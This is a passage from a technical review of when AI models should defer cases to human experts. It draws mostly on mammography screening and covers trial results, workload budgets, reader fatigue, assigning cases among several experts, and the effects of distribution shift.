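Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the rise in sensitivity came from extra detections at screening rather than fewer interval cancers, so it is less direct evidence of benefit than it seems. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, while screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group. Even with 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been about 78%. Some of the extra cancers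 would probably have surfaced at a later screening round, and others might never have caused harm.

Radiologists interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) pointed out that the trial covered only one round of screening. They also questioned whether the result would carry over to the United States, where one radiologist typically reads each exam.

### Which kinds of rule researchers have tested

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies with about 1.03 million exams and grouped the studies by what the AI did. The ratios below compare screening with AI to conventional reading, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

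| Role of the AI | Studies | Cancers detected | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, which sets how many humans read an exam | 5 | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
| Independent reader in place of a human | 6 | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
| Marks on the image for human readers | 2 | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) |

Referral is a form of triage, and the triage studies had the best combination of results. Triage reduced first readings by 44% to 63% in four of the five studies and by 19% in the fifth. Detection stayed level, partly because these studies set their cut-offs to preserve the program's past sensitivity.

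Replacing one reader with AI halved the first readings but often sent more cases to arbitration. In a simulation by Marinovich and colleagues, arbitrated cases roughly quadrupled. Later work by the same group, cited by Sossavi and colleagues, found that simulated arbitration underestimates the effects on detection and recall. This is direct evidence against relying on replayed decisions.

The reviewers counted only two prospective studies among the 13. One was an early report from MASAI. The other, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI as an independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD did not see the AI's results during their own readings. All the review's evidence on rules that leave some exams unread came from simulations.

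Eleven of the 13 studies applied fixed cut-offs to the AI's score, and in the other two the AI only displayed information. Some cut-offs were based on radiologists' past decisions. Yala and colleagues, for example, set theirs at the lowest score among the cancers that radiologists had found in the validation data. But none of the 13 studies trained a policy to predict which cases readers would get wrong, and neither did PRAIM or MASAI.

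Prospective studies of AI in mammography have tested fixed cut-offs on a model's score, but not learned deferral. To test a learned policy, a hospital would have to let it control which cases radiologists read. If the policy only ran in the background while radiologists read every exam as usual, the test would record the same kind of decisions as a replay of past cases.

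## Meeting a workload budget

A workload budget limits how many cases humans can take in a given period. The simplest version is one shared pool of readings, where it doesn't matter which reader takes a case. (Limits for individual experts also require a rule for assigning cases to people.)

### Setting the referral rate

A clinic can refer 15% of cases with a threshold rule by setting the cut-off at the value that 15% of its past uncertainty scores exceed. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because only their order matters. The clinic can set a cut-off on the score from a post-hoc rule in the same way, without retraining the rule.

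The number of referrals still varies by chance. With 1,000 cases a day, a cut-off set to refer 15% of cases produces 150 referrals on average, with a standard deviation of about 11, so the clinic exceeds 150 on nearly half of days. To stay within 150 on 95% of days, it would have to aim for an average of about 132.

A jointly trained policy is harder to set to a target referral rate. Unless developers move a cut-off on its "defer" score, they have to adjust the penalty for each referral and may need to retrain the policy several times, as in the glaucoma study.

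Developers can also build the budget into training. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, set a lower and an upper limit on the referral rate. During training, one penalty grows whenever the policy refers too many cases, and another grows whenever it refers too few. To have the AI handle about 40% of cases, they set the limits at 55% and 65%. In a clinic with 1,000 cases a day, an equally wide band around a 15% referral rate would allow 100 to 200 referrals a day. A new budget would also require retraining the policy.

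### A day with 220 referrals

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 cases a day and its readers have time for 150. Each case's score is the model's chance of error, and the clinic used last month's scores to set a cut-off that 15% of cases exceed. Then one day more cases are uncertain, and 220 exceed the cut-off. The model's chance of error averages 25% for the 150 most uncertain cases and 12% for the other 70. Readers get 5% of referred cases wrong, whichever cases they are.

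The clinic could queue the extra cases. Readers would eventually see all 220 and make about 11 errors, but 70 cases would wait overnight. If the rise continued, the backlog would reach 1,400 cases after 20 working days, more than nine days of reading. Even if the rise lasted only one day, the backlog would tend to remain, because a normal day already uses all 150 readings.

Raising the cut-off until only 150 cases exceed it removes the wait. The model then decides the other 70, and expected errors rise to 15.9 (7.5 by the readers and 8.4 by the model). But the clinic can't find the right cut-off until it has seen that day's scores. Assuming high scores are distributed as they were on the busy day, if the clinic keeps the higher cut-off and the next day is normal, only about 102 cases will exceed it and 48 of the 150 available readings will go unused.

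The third option is to rank each day's cases and refer the top 150. On the busy day, this selects the same cases as a correctly raised cut-off, and on the next day it still uses every available reading.

| Response | Expected errors on the 220 cases | Cases waiting overnight | Cases for readers next day, if the mix is normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue the extra cases | 11.0 | 70 | 220 |
| Raise the cut-off and keep it there | 15.9 | 0 | about 102 |
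| Rank each day's batch | 15.9 | 0 | 150 |

Ranking has drawbacks too. Staff have to wait for the whole batch, so ranking suits screening better than emergency care. Unless the clinic also set a minimum score, it would refer 150 cases on a quiet day even if the model could safely decide some of them. And two cases with the same score could be handled differently on different days, with one going to a reader and the other staying with the model.

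The worst choice would be to keep the old cut-off and let the model decide the cases the readers don't reach. If the readers take cases in order of arrival, the 70 left over are a random selection of the 220, and expected errors rise to about 22.

British screening readers already work in batches, typically going through 30 to 50 women's mammograms without a break at an average of two women a minute, according to the trial protocol *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. The clinic should still rank the whole day's cases together. If it referred the top six from every batch of 40, a batch with ten difficult cases would leave four of them to the model, while a batch with fewer than six would send easy cases to readers.

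A budget in minutes may also be safer than a budget in cases. At two a minute, 150 readings take 75 minutes. But the same 150 readings take almost three hours at 67 seconds each, which is what PRAIM's radiologists averaged on exams without a "normal" tag.

### Which score catches the most errors

With a fixed budget, researchers can compare scores by error capture, the share of the model's errors that are among the referred cases. Referring a random 20% of cases captures about 20% of the errors, and a useful score captures many more.

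Maganti and Gowda (2026), in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, measured this for segmentation, where a model labels every pixel in an image, for example as blood vessel or background. On images of retinal vessels, skin lesions and polyps, they compared plain uncertainty with a learned score from a second model, trained to predict where the segmentation was wrong. Its training used no records of human errors, so the study compares two ways of finding the segmentation model's mistakes.

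At a budget of 20% of pixels, the learned score captured more errors than plain uncertainty in 16 of 18 combinations of data set, network and uncertainty method. It was significantly worse in one of the remaining two and not clearly different in the other. The gains were largest where plain uncertainty was weak. In one test on polyp images, the share of errors captured rose from 58.0% to 86.8%.

The results were less favorable when the error rate on kept pixels was averaged over all referral rates, with plain uncertainty ahead in three of the 18 combinations. A score can be better at a 20% referral rate and worse at others, so the most relevant results for a clinic with a fixed budget are those at its own rate.

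The share of errors a rule catches also depends on what it refers. In another test on polyp images, the same kind of uncertainty estimate captured 46.2% of errors when the rule referred fixed blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, but 80.4% when it referred the most uncertain 16-pixel patches. An earlier study, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026), compared a stored cut-off with one calculated from each image's own scores, which resembles ranking each batch. Image-specific cut-offs gave the best result, removing about 80% of errors when the rule referred 25% of pixels. A poor combination of uncertainty method and cut-off removed less than a third as many errors.

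Maganti and Gowda assumed that reviewers correct every referred pixel, and they did not test any readers. Error capture therefore has the same weakness as selective accuracy and would also favor referring the faint shadows in the earlier test of 1,000 mammograms. The researchers also fitted the learned score on only four images for one of the two retinal data sets.

### When referred cases wait

If a clinic lets cases queue, the delay caused by a referral depends on how many cases are already waiting. The new case has to wait for those ahead of it, and later ones have to wait behind it. A referral that is worthwhile when the readers are free may not be when they have a long backlog.

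*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models an online platform with limited capacity for human review. Its algorithm selects which posts to send to reviewers and in what order. It balances the harm from posts that nobody reviews against the harm from delay, while learning from the reviewers' decisions how to classify posts.

In October 2026, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a simpler case in which a fixed language model answers questions and can pass them to experts. Let h be the probability that the model's answer is right. The best rule refers a question when

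cost of an error × (1 − h) > cost of a review + expected cost of the extra waiting

This is Chow's rule with a referral cost that grows with the queue. In their main experiments, an error cost 1, a review cost 0.25 and each waiting question cost 0.03 per round. The experts had a 35% chance of finishing a question in each round. For the final round, these numbers give the following cut-offs:

| Questions already waiting | Cost of extra waiting | Refer if the model's accuracy is below |
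|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.66 | 9% |

Earlier in the run, the cut-offs can only be lower, because a referral may also delay questions that have not yet arrived.

At the start, h is unknown. The system asks the language model the same question 20 times and uses the share of matching answers as a confidence score, then learns how accurate the model is at each level of agreement. It learns this only from the questions it refers, after an expert has answered them. If the model got its first few answers right at some level, a system that used the average accuracy would stop referring questions at that level and might never correct its estimate, even if the model was usually wrong there. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which leads to more referrals until there is enough evidence.

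Tests of the method used mathematical and medical questions, two small language models and a simulated queue. They measured regret, which is how much worse a policy performs than the best policy for a system that already knows the true accuracies. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers matched, the models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A version that treated the agreement score as a calibrated probability had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning version. On the mathematical questions, where the score was more informative, that version was generally competitive with the standard version of the method.

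Taking the queue into account greatly reduced regret when the experts were slow but didn't help when they answered every question before the next one arrived. The study assumes that the experts are always right, so its rule is a threshold on the model's accuracy that changes with the queue. The study therefore doesn't show how human errors should affect referral when experts are busy.

### Spreading a total budget over time

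A clinic might instead have a fixed number of readings for a longer period, such as 3,000 for a month of 20 working days. Reid, Sühr and colleagues (2024), in *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints*, designed a method for budgets of this kind. For each case, the system estimates how well the human and the model would do and how much time the human would need. It refers the case when

estimated human result − price × estimated human time > estimated model result

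The penalty on time rises when a case takes more time than the budget allows on average, and falls when it takes less. The estimates start out optimistic, so the system tries both options before it settles on one. Because the budget is an average, a busy day could use 220 readings if later days used fewer. But the method doesn't model a queue, so it can't prevent 220 readings from being requested on a day when only 150 are available.

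Reid and colleagues compared their learned method with the best possible threshold on the model's expected performance. On artificial data where human and model had exactly opposite strengths, the learned method was not much better than the threshold. That fits the ranking condition, since the human was strongest on the cases where the model was weakest. When human skill was unrelated to the model's, the learned method did clearly better. It could also save time by referring cases that humans would finish quickly, while the threshold ignored how long humans would take.

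The researchers also replayed real human answers. In one task, 396 people had chosen which items to pack to get the highest value within a weight limit. A simple algorithm did almost as well on average, but it did well on different problems than the people did. With no budget limit, the combined system did better than either the people or the algorithm alone. With a limited budget, it fell substantially further short of the best possible result, partly because it had fewer human answers to learn from.

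In the other task, 145 people had classified distorted photographs. When there was human time for only about a quarter of the photographs, the method did much worse if the model was weak. Some people took far longer than others, and the system couldn't predict who would be slow or when. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* argues that general methods of this kind are not designed to minimize deferral loss, the learned-deferral counterpart of system error.

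### When readers tire

Readers may become less accurate as they tire, and a workload budget doesn't account for this. Suppose a reader is right 95% of the time for the first 100 readings of the day and 85% after that. If the model has a 90% chance of being right on a case, referring it improves expected accuracy only during those first 100 readings and lowers it afterwards. An early referral also uses up one of the reader's more accurate readings, which a harder case might need later. The best rule therefore depends on how many cases the reader has already read that day and which cases are likely to come.

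Zhang and colleagues' referral policy takes as input the image and the number of cases referred so far. They train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each correct decision by the human or the model over a session of 100 or 200 images. The policy can learn to withhold a referral to keep the human accurate on later images.

Their experiments simulate fatigue with an artificial reader that improves briefly and then declines along an S-shaped curve drawn from psychological research. The reader's accuracy depends only on the number of earlier referrals, so hard images are no more tiring or likely to cause a mistake than easy ones. Across four image collections, the method's accuracy, averaged over all referral rates, was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the best competing learned method's. On one collection, the advantage was 0.8 points when the reader stayed accurate and 5.0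 points when the reader's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 images.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues used a curve from real mammogram readers, whose sensitivity had fallen from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. They applied it to simulated readers' answers on colon tissue images, and their method again did best.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* does not assume a particular curve. Its referral rule also takes into account whether the reader's most recent known answer was right. In a replay of 200 real answers from each of three people who had labelled everyday photographs, this rule raised system accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over a learned rule that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. The system gets results only for the cases it refers, so if it rarely refers any, it can't detect that a tired reader has recovered.

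It is unclear how much this matters in screening. Psychologists call a decline in performance during repetitive work the vigilance decrement. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) defines it as falling sensitivity or rising specificity. In a workshop study of 197 radiologists, cited in the paper on expert drift, specificity was instead lower in the late morning (71.7%) than in the early morning (82.7%). A tired reader could therefore miss more cancers or recall more healthy women, and these problems would call for different changes to a referral rule.

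The largest study, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found no such decline among 360 readers in real screening of 1,069,566 women. As readers went through 200 women's mammograms after a break, their sensitivity and the number of cancers found per 1,000 women did not change, and their speed and accuracy improved. At the lower end of the confidence interval, the odds of detection fall by about 11% over 100 mammograms, which is less than in the curve that Zhang and colleagues borrowed.

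If three readers shared 150 referrals, each would read 50, about one ordinary batch. But most mammograms in the large study were probably easy to read, unlike referred cases, so clinics would need to measure accuracy over a session of referrals before deciding whether to use a rule that allows for fatigue.

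## Choosing among several human experts

A threshold can indicate that a case should go to a human, but not which one. The choice matters because experts often have different strengths. *MPD²-Router* (2026) describes two experts who caught most of the glaucoma cases in REFUGE, a collection of retinal photographs, but raised many false alarms, and another who raised fewer false alarms but missed more cases.

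### The cheapest option for each case

The best rule for several experts is to calculate the expected cost of every option, including the model, and choose the lowest. Suppose an error costs 1, a_j(x) is the probability that expert j gets case x right, and c_j is the fee for that expert's time. The expected costs are:

keep the case: 1 − p_max(x)

refer it to expert j: 1 − a_j(x) + c_j

*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) derives this rule without fees. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) allows each expert's cost to combine errors and a fee.

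Suppose a hospital has two radiologists. Dr. A is good at finding masses in dense tissue, and Dr. B is good at judging calcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer. A reading by either costs 0.05.

| Kind of image | Images | Model wrong | Dr. A wrong | Dr. B wrong | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass in dense tissue | 100 | 30% | 10% | 27% | Dr. A, at 0.15 |
| Calcifications | 100 | 20% | 24% | 8% | Dr. B, at 0.13 |
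| Clear | 800 | 1% | 2% | 2% | Model, at 0.01 |

The model alone would make 58 errors. Sending each difficult image to the right radiologist reduces the total to 26. If a coin toss decides which radiologist reads each image, the expected total is 42.5, so about half the benefit is lost. If the hospital sends each image to the wrong radiologist, the total is 59, which is worse than never referring.

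The choice of reader can also determine whether a case is worth referring. If a coin toss decides who reads a calcification image, referring it has an expected loss of 0.16 + 0.05 = 0.21, slightly more than the 0.20 for leaving it with the model, so the image is worth referring only if Dr. B is likely to read it.

Extra information can change which expert is best. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose both an expert and what additional information to acquire for that expert. An expert who would be the second choice without the information can become the first choice if the information prevents enough errors to justify acquiring it.

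### Training with several experts

Verma and colleagues extended both of the main single-expert losses. In the first version, the network gets an added "defer" output for each expert, and the loss on one case is

loss = −log(output for the true answer) − Σ_j [M_j = Y] × log(output for "defer to expert j")

Each expert who was right adds a term that raises that expert's output, and the system then follows the largest output. To include fees, Mao and colleagues replace the bracket with one minus the expert's cost.

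As with a single expert, these outputs can imply accuracies above 100%. With several experts, an error in one estimate also affects the others, because expert j's estimated accuracy is that expert's output divided by one minus the sum of all the "defer" outputs. If the outputs for Dr. A and Dr. B are 0.4 and 0.3, Dr. A's implied accuracy is 133%. If Dr. B's output rises to 0.4, Dr. A's implied accuracy rises to 200%, even though Dr. A's output has not changed.

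The one-versus-all version, with its separate yes-or-no question about each expert, avoids both problems, although Verma and colleagues found trade-offs between the two versions in practice. They also use the estimates to pick a group of experts when a service wants more than one opinion. The group's size varies by case.

The two-stage version suits a model that the hospital can't change. It treats the finished model as one more expert and trains only the network that chooses among them. As *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* presents it, the loss is

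loss = −Σ_k (1 − cost of option k) × log(output for option k)

where k covers the model and every human. If readings are free and only Dr. A got a case right, only Dr. A's term remains, and training raises that output at the expense of the others.

These losses are consistent, but Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) point out that they are not realizable-consistent when costs depend on errors, so a network of limited size may fail to find a perfect division of the cases. Their new losses for joint training are realizable-consistent, but only if they avoid the logarithm that the earlier versions use. Their two-stage losses are realizable-consistent for two experts, and for more under additional assumptions.

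### Why more experts can mean more errors

Adding an expert can't make the best possible system worse, because the system can ignore that expert. But *When More Experts Hurt* shows that adding experts can make training worse. When the model has an extra output for each expert, the ideal output for an answer is the answer's probability divided by one plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. Each new expert therefore shrinks the ideal outputs for the answers.

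Suppose an image has a 70% chance of being normal and a 30% chance of showing cancer, and every expert is right 80% of the time. With one expert, the ideal outputs for "normal" and "cancer" are 0.39 and 0.17. With eight experts, they are 0.095 and 0.041. The gap shrinks from 0.22 to about 0.05, so a small training error is more likely to give the wrong answer the higher output.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, identify another problem. If six of eight experts are right about a case, the loss contains seven terms for it, so the case has about seven times as much influence as it would in ordinary training. Cases that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on cases where the choice of expert matters least.

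*When More Experts Hurt* proposes a remedy called PiCCE, for "pick the confident and correct expert". On each training case, it rewards only the expert with the highest current output among those who were right. This replaces the sum of the experts' accuracies in the formula with the chance that at least one expert is right, which never exceeds 1. The table shows system error as the number of experts grows. The dog specialists were simulated, while the experts in MiceBone and Chaoyang were real people.

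| Test | Number of experts | Added outputs | One-versus-all | PiCCE, added outputs | PiCCE, one-versus-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, dog specialists | 4 to 20 | 42.7% to 48.0% | 45.8% to 66.6% | 42.1% to 41.3% | 42.4% to 42.3% |
| MiceBone | 2 to 8 | 15.2% to 16.7% | 14.9% to 16.7% | 15.2% to 13.4% | 14.1% to 13.0% |
| Chaoyang | 2 to 8 | 1.3% to 3.4% | 1.5% to 2.5% | 1.2% to 2.0% | 1.5% to 1.0% |

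On MiceBone, the share of cases that the model with added outputs kept fell from 61% to 44%. The experts handled a larger share of the cases, but the system still made more errors. PiCCE prevented this increase in error in most of the tests, but when it was used with added outputs, its error on Chaoyang still rose.

PiCCE can also keep a specialist from being chosen. When two experts are right, it raises the higher of their two outputs and lowers the other, so a small early lead can become permanent. Montreuil and colleagues tested this in a simulation that included a specialist in a rare kind of case. On cases that the specialist and other experts all got right, the model trained with PiCCE never chose the specialist, while the model trained with their own loss chose the specialist 99.4% of the time.

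Their loss uses an ordinary softmax for the possible answers and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert. On CIFAR-10 photographs with simulated experts whose skills overlapped, the system's accuracy was about 92% with 8, 16 or 32 experts. With the asymmetric softmax loss described earlier, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 78.3% over the same range. The classifier alone reached about 91%, so referral with their loss added only about one point.

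The new loss also gave the highest system accuracy in a test that used labels from up to 20 real people and kept the underlying network fixed. With a fixed network, using this loss amounts to training a classifier and a separate predictor of each person's errors, which is close to the simple approach that Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying first.

### Few cases have a reading from every expert

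In their basic form, these losses require every expert's answer on every training case, which screening records rarely contain. If ten radiologists share the double reading of 10,000 mammograms equally, each reads 2,000. At 9 cancers per 1,000 women and the sensitivity that Leibig and colleagues measured, each radiologist sees about 18 cancers and misses about two of them. Any two radiologists have only about 220 mammograms in common.

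Existing records can also be misleading. If a hospital already gives its best radiologist the hardest cases, that radiologist's error rate may look worse than a colleague's. *MPD²-Router* partly deals with this by comparing its system with each expert only on the photographs that expert graded. This makes each comparison with the system fair, but it doesn't allow a direct comparison between two experts who graded different photographs.

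One remedy is to estimate the missing answers. Bary and colleagues describe a method by Nguyen and colleagues (2025) that uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the missing answers with the current model and refitting the model using those estimates. The method also builds workload limits into the training, so developers can control how much work goes to each expert. However, the estimates depend on patterns in the answers that experts did give. If Dr. B has never read an image with calcifications, estimation cannot reveal whether Dr. B is good at reading them.

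Another remedy is to collect fewer, better-chosen answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* starts from cases whose correct answers are known. For each case, it picks one expert at random and compares the referral rules that still fit the answers collected. The more those rules differ about that expert on that case, the more likely the method is to ask the expert for an answer.

Answers that were unlikely to be requested then get more weight, so that the sample still represents all the cases. If the system picks one of four experts at random and queries that expert half of the time, each answer counts eight times. The method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert queries, and the reduction grew with the number of experts. It would suit a hospital that pays radiologists to read old images for a study, because the hospital can decide who reads what, but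 it can't fill gaps in existing records.

### When experts join, leave or change

Most of these methods assume that the experts available in use are the ones seen in training. When a new radiologist arrives, the hospital has no record of that person's errors. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor et al., 2024) addresses this by training the referral rule on a range of experts and giving it a small set of past decisions by whoever is available. The rule learns to adapt to a person from such a set, so it can handle experts who were not in the training data. The method worked on traffic signs and skin lesions, especially when the experts differed widely.

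A small set of decisions alone gives only a rough estimate of a new reader's accuracy. If the reader gets nine out of ten cases right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to almost 100%. The method can do better only if people's errors follow patterns, so that a mistake on one kind of image helps predict mistakes on others. A screening program would also have to add extra cancer cases to the set.

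*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns while in use. The available experts can change with every case, and their accuracy can drift. The system receives feedback only on whether the option it chose was right. To avoid settling too early on a poor choice, it occasionally picks an available option at random.

The system's average disadvantage compared with the best fixed rule in a family of simple linear rules provably shrinks over time. Under general assumptions, the upper bound on that disadvantage halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold. Under a stricter condition, it halves with each fourfold increase.

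The random choices would be a serious obstacle in medicine because they include the model's possible answers as well as the experts. With three readers, two possible answers and a random choice on 5% of cases, the system would clear 1% of women and recall another 1% without regard to their images. A hospital could limit the random choices to the human readers, but the proof does not cover that version. The method also requires feedback on whether each decision was right before the next case is handled, but a missed cancer may take years to surface.

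### Limits for each expert

A rule that chooses the best expert for each case may overload one person, even with perfect estimates of everyone's accuracy. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *DeferredSeg* when they trained a system to refer parts of medical images to experts. They added a penalty for sending too much work to one expert and too little to another, and tested the system on simulated expert outlines and existing annotations by clinicians. A training penalty encourages balance, but it does not guarantee that a reader with time for 40 cases gets no more than 40, and it cannot adjust when someone is out sick.

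A hard limit requires looking at several cases together. Suppose Dr. A and Dr. B each have time for one more case:

| | Dr. A right | Dr. B right |
|---|---|---|
| First case | 95% | 90% |
| Second case | 90% | 60% |

If the system assigns the cases in order, Dr. A gets the first and Dr. B gets the second, and the expected number of correct answers is 1.55. The opposite assignment raises it to 1.80. Dr. B should get the first case, despite being slightly worse at it, because Dr. A's advantage over Dr. B is larger on the second.

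*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduces DeCCaF, a system for making such assignments. Its first component is an ordinary classifier, and its second is a model that estimates the probability that a particular expert will be right about a particular case. The second model covers the whole team and takes the expert's identity as an input, so it can learn from one expert's judgment per case and apply what it learns about one person to others.

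For each batch, a solver then searches for the assignment with the highest expected number of correct answers, given how many cases each person can take. The hospital can change these limits from day to day without retraining. Finding the best assignment can take very long, so the researchers stopped the solver after 60 seconds. They saw no significant improvement from running it longer.

The test used one million synthetic bank account applications based on real ones, and 1.1% of the synthetic applications were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated fraud analysts reviewed them. The analysts' chance of error depended on the application's details and the alert model's score. In the training records, each flagged application had a decision from one randomly chosen analyst.

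The classifier and the nine analysts each received about a tenth of the flagged applications. The table compares DeCCaF with random assignment and with the one-versus-all method, which moved to its next choice of expert when the first had no time left. The figures are average costs per 100 applications, counting a missed fraud as 1.

| Legitimate applications flagged | False alarms that cost as much as one missed fraud | Random | One-versus-all | DeCCaF |
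|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 18 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 18 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in every row, but its advantage in the first row was too small to be conclusive. The one-versus-all method did no better than random assignment in three of the six rows. In the rows where a missed fraud cost as much as 88 false alarms, both DeCCaF and one-versus-all ranked each analyst's chance of being right slightly worse than a coin toss would. DeCCaF could still gain in those rows by choosing well which applications to leave to the classifier.

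Alves and colleagues also warn that a system like theirs could send the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, whose measured performance would then fall. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases. This would allow fair comparisons among analysts and provide data for retraining the system.

### Combining a threshold with a rota

Supporters of thresholds can reply that choosing which cases to refer and choosing who reads them are separate problems. A hospital could refer cases by uncertainty and then assign them by rota, or by specialty if staff can tell which specialty a case needs. This requires no model of anyone's errors and makes it easy to add new staff.

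In the example with Dr. A and Dr. B, a threshold set for 200 readings refers the masses and the calcifications, which are the right cases. Assigning them by rota would lead to 42.5 errors, while sending the masses to Dr. A and the calcifications to Dr. B would lead to 26, as few as with the best rule. For each referred case, the expected loss from a rota is the best reader's accuracy on that case minus the average accuracy of all the readers. In this example, the loss averages about 8 percentage points.

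A poor choice of cases is harder to fix. If the threshold refers images on which every reader does worse than the model, assigning them to different readers does not help. The ranking condition from the single-expert setting still applies, but it now uses the accuracy of whoever would read the case.

Using a rota loses little accuracy when readers have similar strengths. Suppose two radiologists are each 4 percentage points more accurate than the other on a different half of the referred cases. Compared with sending every case to the better reader, a rota lowers accuracy on referred cases by 2 points on average. At a referral rate of 15%, that is 3 extra errors per 1,000 cases overall.

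The loss can also be small when one reader is much better than another, if both have to read a full share. Suppose Dr. C is right on 95% of masses and 85% of calcifications, while Dr. D is right on 90% and 80%. If each reads 100 images, they get 175 out of 200 right whether Dr. C reads the masses and Dr. D the calcifications or the other way around. With fixed workloads, the assignment matters only if the gap between the readers varies by kind of case.

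The random assignment in Alves and colleagues' test closely resembles a threshold with a rota, since a cut-off on the alert model's score selected the applications, which were then assigned to analysts at random. DeCCaF reduced costs by 1% to 19% compared with this arrangement. But the analysts' errors were simulated using a fixed formula based on the details of each application, and real people's errors may be harder to predict. A hospital that starts with a rota would at least collect records useful for testing this, because random assignment gives every reader a comparable mix of referred cases.

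## When images, readers or records change

A hospital fits its referral rule to past images, readers and records, and any of these can change once the rule is in use. Researchers call this a distribution shift. One argument for thresholds is that simple rules are less affected by it. A threshold rule requires fitting little more than the model and a cut-off, whereas a learned policy also depends on an estimate of human accuracy, which can go out of date.

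### A new scanner

Suppose a clinic refers every mammogram that scores between 0.1 and 0.9, about 150 of its 1,000 daily cases. It then buys a scanner whose sharper images push the model's scores towards 0 and 1, so 90 of those 150 cases are no longer referred, and the readers notice only that they have less work. The model is no better at reading these 90 cases than before. If it gets 25% of them wrong and readers would have got 5% wrong, the system makes 18 more errors a day.

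Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, warn that a new scanner or a software update can change clinically important measures of performance even when the area under the ROC curve does not fall. For example, if new software lowers every score a little, the ranking of cases stays the same, but a cancer that would have scored 0.15 may score 0.08, and the model then clears it.

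Hospitals can look for such changes in a silent trial, in which they run a model on current patients without acting on its output. Kelly and colleagues ran their mammography system this way on 9,266 cases at 12 sites and found a shift that required recalibrating the threshold. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a steeper performance drop in a model for young children with obstructed kidneys. The new patients were younger than those in the training data (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), right-sided obstructions were more common, and the images looked different even after the same preprocessing. Adding age and side to the model's inputs helped only slightly.

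A learned policy built on the same model has these failures too, and it can also misestimate the reader's accuracy. Suppose readings are free and radiologists get 95% of a certain kind of image right on either scanner. The model correctly gives its answer an 85% chance of being right, but the policy's estimate of the radiologists' accuracy drops to 80% because the new images differ from its training data. The policy therefore leaves the case to the model, while a 90% threshold would refer it to a radiologist.

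The extra estimate can also lead a policy to refer a case that the threshold wrongly keeps. If the model is overconfident and gives its answer a probability of 0.93 when the true figure is 0.80, the threshold keeps the case. A policy that still puts the radiologists' accuracy at 95% refers it, because 95% is higher than the model's 93%.

Experiments don't clearly favor either uncertainty thresholds or learned deferral policies. Some uncertainty scores kept working on noisy retinal photographs, but others failed, as did the learned policies. The models themselves failed on photographs from a new camera. Soen and colleagues list distribution shift among the conditions in which simple score-based rules can go wrong.

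However, a threshold is easier to repair than a policy that uses the whole image, because such a policy has no single number to adjust. Roschewitz and colleagues propose a method that recalibrates a model automatically, without correct answers for the new images. A clinic could do something similar by hand. If 15% of cases exceeded the old uncertainty cut-off, it could choose a new one that 15% of the new scores exceed. CoDoC's cut-offs also depend on a single score, and its developers refitted them for a new center.

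Matching the new scores to the old ones assumes that the mix of patients has stayed the same. If the new scanner serves a clinic where more women have symptoms, more of the scores should be high, and matching would hide a real increase in disease.

### New readers and changing readers

A threshold that doesn't account for readers refers the same cases when the readers change, but the results can be very different. In the earlier example with groups A, B and C, referring group C is the right choice as long as readers get 95% of every group right, and the system makes 52 errors. If the colleague who was good at group C leaves and accuracy on that group falls to 65%, the threshold still refers group C, and the total rises to 112 errors. The model's scores and the referral rate stay the same, so they don't reveal the problem.

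A learned policy also makes 112 errors at first, because its estimates describe the old team. Once enough new readings of group C are available, retraining can switch its referrals to group B, which reduces the total to 82.

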